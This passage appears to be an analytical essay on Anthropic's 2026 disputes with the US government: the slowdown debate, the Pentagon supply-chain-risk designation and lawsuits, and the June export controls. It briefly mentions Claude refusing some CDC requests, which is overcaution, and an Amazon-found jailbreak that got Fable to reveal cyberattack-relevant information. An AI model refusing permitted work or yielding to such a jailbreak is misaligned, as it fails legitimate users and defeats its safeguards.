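The commercial facts partly support the charge. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row, was beating OpenAI, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A leading company has more reason than its competitors to favor a rule that preserves their current ranking.

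Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call may be sincere but thinks a slowdown would also help the leading developers strategically, by giving them time to reduce what he calls overhangs. In AI, an overhang generally means a build-up of some resource or ability faster than anyone can put it to use. Hostile readers saw narrower advantages in the essay's other requests. *dario, please!*, a post on the blog POP RDI; RET;, accuses Amodei of wanting regulation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Open-weight models and distillation both help cheaper competitors catch up with companies like Anthropic.

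Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on its design. A ceiling on capability would hurt the leader most, because the companies behind it could keep improving until they reached the ceiling too. A limit on the rate of improvement would largely preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei asks for a limit on the rate of "unchecked" progress, which would also favour companies that are good at passing safety checks, as Anthropic believes it is. The critics are right that his version suits the company. It might also be the better policy, since a ceiling would require governments to decide which level of capability is too dangerous, and they do not yet know how to measure that well.

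Amodei anticipated the accusation. He writes that Anthropic has supported "well-considered regulation" in spite of it, and has tried to put "prudence over profit". Outsiders cannot check this claim about motive. Anthropic also agreed to let outside evaluators see its internal work and report its incidents before any competitor had promised to do the same. That is better evidence, because the arrangement could embarrass Anthropic when it is about to sell shares.

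Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, so nobody should rely on AI companies to restrain AI companies. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. (Altman had just ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, partly on safety grounds, though he also hinted that the business was not ready.) Karpf also rejects the comparison with banking, because bank supervisors have influence only when the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, and METR cannot impose any.

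This criticism of the first step on its own is sound, because an evaluator could publicly report a broken promise but had no power to hold Anthropic to it. But Amodei did not intend the step to stand alone. He also asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in June he had asked for a public power to block dangerous models. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These include embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf and Amodei disagree less than Karpf's title suggests, since both want governments to set limits that companies cannot set for themselves.

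Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for the antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they also wanted to let companies hold safety talks, under a different structure. Their suspicion is understandable, because permission to coordinate on safety could become cover for coordinating on prices or keeping out new competitors. Much would depend on how narrowly the government drew the exemption and who supervised the talks.

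### Why not slow down alone?

Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made the simpler objection that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without any regulatory framework. No law compels Anthropic to train its next model as fast as possible, so if Amodei believes that the current pace could lead to disaster, he could slow his own company immediately.

Amodei answers that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company acting alone would lose ground, as the signatories of the July statement had recognised. He also has a longer-standing reason for staying near the front. Anthropic's strategy is to influence its competitors by succeeding, and it would set few standards for them if it fell behind.

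The weakness of this answer is that every leading company can give it. Each can call for restraint, explain that it cannot go first and continue at full speed. The one commitment Anthropic made alone, on evaluators, would make its conduct easier to check but would not by itself slow development. Anthropic could have added a modest delay of its own, long enough to test whether the others would follow. But a small delay by one company would hardly change when the industry reached dangerous capabilities, and it would certainly set the company back somewhat. How persuasive Amodei's answer is depends mostly on whether one trusts Anthropic to behave better as a leading developer than whoever would replace it. Coxon, who had just left the company, feared that it would eventually cut corners like everyone else.

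### Anthropic's replies to Trump

Anthropic's public response to the president was muted, at least in the coverage of the following two weeks. On 14 September, Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Scribner's article about the insult, published the same day, contains no reply from Anthropic and does not mention a refusal to comment.

The closest thing to an answer is a post on X in which Amodei promoted the benefits of AI. Curi and Caputo link to it in their report of 24 September. The number in the post's web address, which encodes the time of posting, shows that it was posted on 23 September, nine days after the insult. Amodei had already written about AI's benefits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opens with the diseases AI might cure and his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later. Writing about them again gave him a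 way to dispute Trump's treatment of people who worried about AI as people who wanted it to fail.

Curi and Caputo reported on a memo circulating in the White House that attacked Amodei over his supposed links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For Anthropic's side, they relied largely on older interviews in which Amodei and his colleagues had denied belonging to the movement.

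Anthropic had reasons to avoid a public quarrel. Curi and Caputo describe the attacks as worrying for investors ahead of a share sale they expected to set a record. US securities law also restricts what a company may say to promote itself before a listing, although Amodei had still published a long essay.

That essay already answered each of Trump's main points. Amodei had argued that coordination could preserve the American lead, whereas Trump claimed that a slowdown would hand it to China. Amodei had also cited the Hugging Face break-in, a real incident, which counters Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. His argument about China needs more support than his evidence that AI systems can go wrong, because it assumes either that the companies could slow down by less than their lead or that China could be brought into an agreement.

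Trump's boast that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'" was too vague to answer point by point, and Anthropic was already challenging the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label in court. A federal appeals court rejected that challenge on 25 September. Two days later, Trump told reporters he was about to have dinner with Amodei (Finley, 2026, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*).

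## The Pentagon dispute over military use of Claude

The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label grew out of contract talks that began in the autumn of 2025. By then, American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed account of how the relationship broke down is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government.

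### Two restrictions on military use

Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

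During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's restrictions without making an exception for the company.

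The practical stakes were smaller than the dispute made them seem. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions. Amodei said Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses and that he knew of no user who had encountered the restrictions on the other 1% or 2%.

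The Pentagon's concern was who decides how the military uses Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Michael complained more specifically that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic had apparently offered this to make the limits more flexible, but a defence official would understandably not want to phone a supplier for permission during an operation.

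Amodei had a different reason for each restriction. He thought some mass surveillance was legal only because it "was just never useful before the era of AI", so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. For the weapons restriction, he cited the "basic unpredictability" of current models. He did not categorically oppose fully autonomous weapons, and he thought Congress should ultimately set the limits (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*).

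### The deadline and Trump's order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He also threatened to cancel the $200 million contract. Lin later pointed out that the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential.

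Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Michael then called him "a liar" with a "God complex".

Trump announced the punishment on Truth Social just over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Claude was hard to replace quickly because until that week Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for classified settings. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

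About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, months before the White House memo on the same theme. He also went further than Trump by forbidding any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

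In an interview with CBS News soon afterwards, Amodei said, "we are patriotic Americans." He pointed out that Anthropic had been the first AI company to work with the military in classified settings, and said it drew its red lines because crossing them would be "contrary to American values". Within hours of the two posts, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and a court later counted the war as a factor against Anthropic.

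### What a supply-chain risk designation does

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a risky company from contracts for national security systems, both as a direct supplier and as a subcontractor. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Congress created the power in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

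The power does not extend to other government agencies. It also does not let the secretary stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, which Hegseth had tried to do. A car manufacturer that sells trucks to the army, for example, could still use Claude in its accounts department.

Officials had previously used the designation against foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. According to California Insider, Anthropic was the first American company to receive it. The choice was also strange because the Pentagon was not accusing Anthropic of working for a foreign power, and the dispute had started over terms that Anthropic had stated openly.

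Fortune's reports differ on the date of the designation. Ma reported it on 27 February, while Kahn (2026) placed it in April in one passage of *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* and in March in another. Hegseth announced the designation in a post on 27 February, but the post had no clear legal basis. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither he nor Trump had cited any legal authority. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March, with immediate effect. The April date may come from a court's refusal that month to suspend the designation.

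Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. Because there were two designations, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it has so far won in one and lost in the other.

### Criticism from Trump's allies and the industry

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the president's treatment of Anthropic "attempted corporate murder", according to Mediaite's *Former Trump AI Adviser Torches President’s War on Anthropic*. He thought Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in the company if Hegseth got his way, and said he could no longer recommend starting an AI company in the United States. Ball took Hegseth's post literally, but the formal designation was much narrower and no forced sale followed.

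About a dozen industry representatives, investors and former officials told Politico that the fight had already created major uncertainty for technology companies that work with the government (*'Bitterly ironic': Trump is wrecking his AI agenda with Anthropic spat*, 2026). Industry advocates also thought it undercut the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world, since the government was attacking one of the companies best able to do so.

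Altman told his staff that OpenAI would push for the same two limits as Anthropic. OpenAI then signed a Pentagon contract that allowed "any lawful purpose" and noted that current laws and policies did not permit fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Kahn reports that many users dropped ChatGPT for Claude in response.

In a furious message to employees that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its red lines. He also called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone, but Kahn thinks Amodei was probably right about the administration's motives.

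Anthropic gave two different estimates of the damage. Amodei told CBS that the impact would be "fairly small" because the designation could not lawfully affect customers' non-military work. In court, the company said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, including Hegseth's ban on dealing with it. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Investors were apparently not deterred for long, since its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by the end of June.

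### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. The one in San Francisco challenged the Section 3252 designation and the orders Trump and Hegseth posted online. On 26 March Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*. The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. On 24 April Lin declined to pause her own case.

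Lin gave her main ruling on 27 August, the day Trump's six months ran out. Anthropic won on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it, and misused Section 3252. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

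The free speech claim depended on the government's motive. The government can refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but it cannot punish the company for criticising it. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the measures, so the government had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly.

Lin thought it had failed to do so, and her evidence was strong. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without treating them as a security risk, and officials raised that possibility only after the dispute became public. Michael wrote their justification in a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael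 emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, government agencies were also starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

Michael's memo raised the security concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government could not contradict Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to a model once the military has deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Lin replied that any AI supplier could do this. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company, mainly because of Anthropic's public statements.

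*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Lin's final order as permanently blocking the punitive measures but leaving the military free to choose another supplier.

### The Washington case

The second lawsuit, which challenged the designation under the 2018 law, went directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

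The docket reproduced in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists outside briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the libertarian Cato Institute, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. It lists one outside brief supporting the government, by a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

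This did not help much at the hearing on 19 May. Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that they suggested AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify his decision. Amodei had cited the same unpredictability to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

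The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June after Anthropic asked it to reconsider. Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge the reaffirmation (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two petitions.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the military considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also found that Hegseth had acted constitutionally. The two courts applied different laws to the designations, but they disagreed on the constitutional question, which concerned much the same events.

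The majority's argument is better than the one in Michael's memo. Anthropic trains Claude to behave according to certain values, and no test can cover every situation the military might face. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. A designation can also keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon, which declining to buy Claude would not do.

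But there was very little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model. It had fixed the health agency's problem promptly, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. It had also told the Pentagon exactly which uses it opposed and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. A narrow exclusion from sensitive systems is defensible if courts give the military a lot of deference. The orders of 27 February went far beyond that, and Lin was right to treat them as punishment.

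On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that had backed Anthropic in court, also called the decision troubling for contractors.

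By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch, a suggestive but small sample. In the meantime, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's judgment remained in force against the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans.

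### The phase-out missed its deadline

The Pentagon had not finished removing Claude when the six months ended on 27 August. In early March, its chief information officer had given the department 180 days, or until about 1 September, to do so. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

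The Pentagon took longer to move its classified work off Claude because of the number of systems that contained it, including Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department still had some of this work to transfer, so part of the military still depended on Claude when Trump mocked Amodei three days later. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

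### How the dispute differs from September's

In September, as in February, Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties and presented himself as the person who should decide. He had written in February that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an "out-of-control" AI company. When he boasted of stopping AI "people" from doing bad things, he may have been referring to Anthropic's refusal to lift two safety restrictions in the Pentagon dispute.

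But the February dispute was about what a customer could do with Anthropic's existing models, not how quickly Anthropic should build the next one. An AI company could accept the Pentagon's terms and still want a slowdown, as OpenAI did.

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted to keep limits it had chosen itself, so Hegseth had a reasonable point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military operates. His objection applies much less to the September proposal, in which Amodei asked elected governments to help set the limits and to enforce them on Anthropic too.

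## The June 2026 export controls and the truce that followed

While the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court, other parts of the government became interested in the company's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and said it could find and exploit software weaknesses better than human experts. The company released the model only to selected companies and organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

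### Why officials came back in April

*White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. But Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from models that were already improving rapidly. Even Sacks told people to "take this seriously". He said people always had to ask whether a warning from Anthropic was part of its "Chicken Little routine", but he considered this one "more on the real side".

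On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles was to "hear Dario out" and decide which complaints about Anthropic were nonsense. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), officials worried that hackers could use models like Mythos to breach the financial system, and several agencies, including the Treasury, wanted Mythos for their own defences. Both sides kept the supply-chain-risk designation out of the discussion.

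The officials who came back wanted Anthropic's model, though some still disliked the company. One told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another complained that the company was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and admitted that this was working.

When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he replied, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Four days later he was friendlier in an interview with CNBC (2026). He still said Anthropic's people leaned to the "radical left" and had tried to tell the military how to operate, but he also called them very smart and said "they're shaping up." He said a new Pentagon deal was possible, although he had written in February that the government would not do business with Anthropic again.

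### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand. A source close to the company first said that officials had not objected, but Anthropic later said that they had explicitly approved the launch.

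Relations were already worse than they had been in April. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports both accounts.

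Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to provide information it was supposed to withhold because it could help in a cyberattack. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

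Other accounts make the warning look less accidental. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, as Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Trump later described Amazon as "a competitor and a part owner that turned Anthropic in".

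### The order of 12 June

Export controls limit foreign countries' and foreign nationals' access to a technology. The US government treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States.

An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. But a source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and would not say what the threat was.

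The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

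Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Amodei that day, on Trump's instructions, to warn him the letter was coming. Amodei called back in the evening when he realised he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This account comes from a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If it is right, the administration deliberately used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans too.

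Nolan reports that the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. European politicians were alarmed at how easily Washington could cut off their access. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Dean Ball, who had criticised the Pentagon's measures in February, could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

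### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

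Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was probably right about the technical question, and outsiders supported it. Kahn reports that more than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought Fable had done the kind of ordinary defensive work that every model should be able to help with.

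The government's complaint was as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the flaw. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the order because he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Officials who had spoken up for the company in the spring now felt foolish. "They screwed us," one told Axios. Anthropic's side denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

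Semafor also reported that some government officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a much better reason to act quickly, but Nolan writes that the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

The administration had a reasonable argument for acting before it knew how serious the flaw was. Anthropic had said for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable was the same model behind safeguards, and a major investor had just reported a way to bypass them. An official told Politico that a company could not "tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay away. This argument supports a short pause while experts examine the evidence, but it is a much weaker defence of a 90-minute deadline with no explanation.

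Anthropic was in an awkward position too, because Amodei had asked that same month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In its statement, the company repeated that the government should have this power, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied across the industry.

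### The talks and the G7 lunch

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. Amodei had handled the first calls himself, but Kahn writes that Amodei then let colleagues lead, partly to make the conflict less personal. Tom Brown, a co-founder who had been in charge of securing computing capacity, took over with Sarah Heck, the head of policy, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. One of Axios's sources denied that anyone had replaced Amodei and said Brown was there because he could go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists.

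Anthropic at first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. According to the US official quoted by Axios, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department body that tests AI models) said Anthropic's changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

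Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are consistent only if the Center thought the old safeguards were strong but still wanted this gap closed.

Political relations improved faster. On 17 June Amodei attended a working lunch on AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France, with Trump, other national leaders and several AI executives. Trump told reporters afterwards that the negotiations with Anthropic were "going fine" (Holland, 2026, *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are 'going fine'*). He also called AI "the biggest thing ever" and said it was "both great and could be bad", so "we have to be very careful with it" (Axios, 2026, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*).

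### "Not now, but a week ago, maybe"

The next day Trump gave Marc Caputo of Axios a 45-minute interview, which Axios published on 19 June and summarised in *President Trump talks Iran, Cuba, Israel, AI, and power* (2026). Caputo asked whether Anthropic or its chief executive endangered national security, and Trump replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He said he had left the G7 thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart", according to Axios.

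Trump also praised Amodei's conduct in the dispute, saying he had answered the government "very quickly" and "very responsibly". Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) words this slightly differently, as "behaved very responsibly". The praise is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account from a few days earlier, in which Amodei refused a reasonable request and forced the government to act. Trump may have been thinking of the days after the order, when Anthropic did cooperate.

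Trump accompanied his praise with a threat, saying of the liability Amodei faced, "People get put in prison immediately for that," without naming an offence. He also declined to rule out using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, though he was "not sure I have to do that". But he said he did not want to shut the company down, because the United States was beating China "by a lot". Anthropic responded that it was grateful to the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

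### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic still had to negotiate wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

By then, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The government's caution toward OpenAI makes it less likely that the June order was simply a way to hurt Anthropic. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the model's general release, while its order to Anthropic removed a product people were already using.

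Anthropic made several promises when the controls ended. It would give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. The draft score depended on four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
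- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

On such a scale, a jailbreak that unlocked only what weaker models already offered would score low on the first item. If government and industry had agreed on a scale by early June, they could at least have argued about the same question.

Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He also pointed out that Anthropic had a strong reason to keep the truce, since investors in its planned share sale would dislike the risk that the government could switch off its best models whenever it chose.

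### July to early September

In July, members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department about the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and had not needed to. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, but he insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). The government may well have run its own tests, but it had very little time for them, because it issued the order the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

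Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the review process in Trump's June executive order. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

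The truce held through two events that might have ended it. On 28 July, Amodei signed the staff statement asking the government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. On 27 August, a federal judge ruled against the administration in one of the two supply-chain-risk cases. The other case continued.

Lutnick gave the clearest sign of reconciliation on 1 September, five days after that ruling. Mike Allen of Axios asked him in an interview whether he trusted Amodei (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Lutnick said yes, because the administration trusted Anthropic and the company had met its demands. "They're back on the right side," he added. He spoke about the company rather than Amodei himself, and he was much more openly enthusiastic about Brown, whom he introduced to G20 ministers in North Carolina the next day.

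Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, praised Trump in return. He told the ministers, "I really love Trump's post from earlier this week", referring to a post in which the president had praised data centres. In June, Kahn had described Anthropic as a company that refused to flatter the White House, but by September Brown was willing to flatter it a little.

### An old hostility or a new quarrel?

Less than two weeks after Lutnick's interview was published, Trump publicly mocked Amodei. One explanation is that the administration had never stopped disliking Anthropic and the summer was just a pause.

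There is plenty of old resentment to support this. Kahn reports that Amodei had once called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris. His sister Daniela, another founder, had donated to Harris's campaign. Anthropic hired several of President Biden's AI officials and took its legal work away from two law firms that had settled with Trump. In April, while Wiles and Bessent were making peace, Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" before Congress. Trump's September boast that he had stopped Amodei also suggests resentment.

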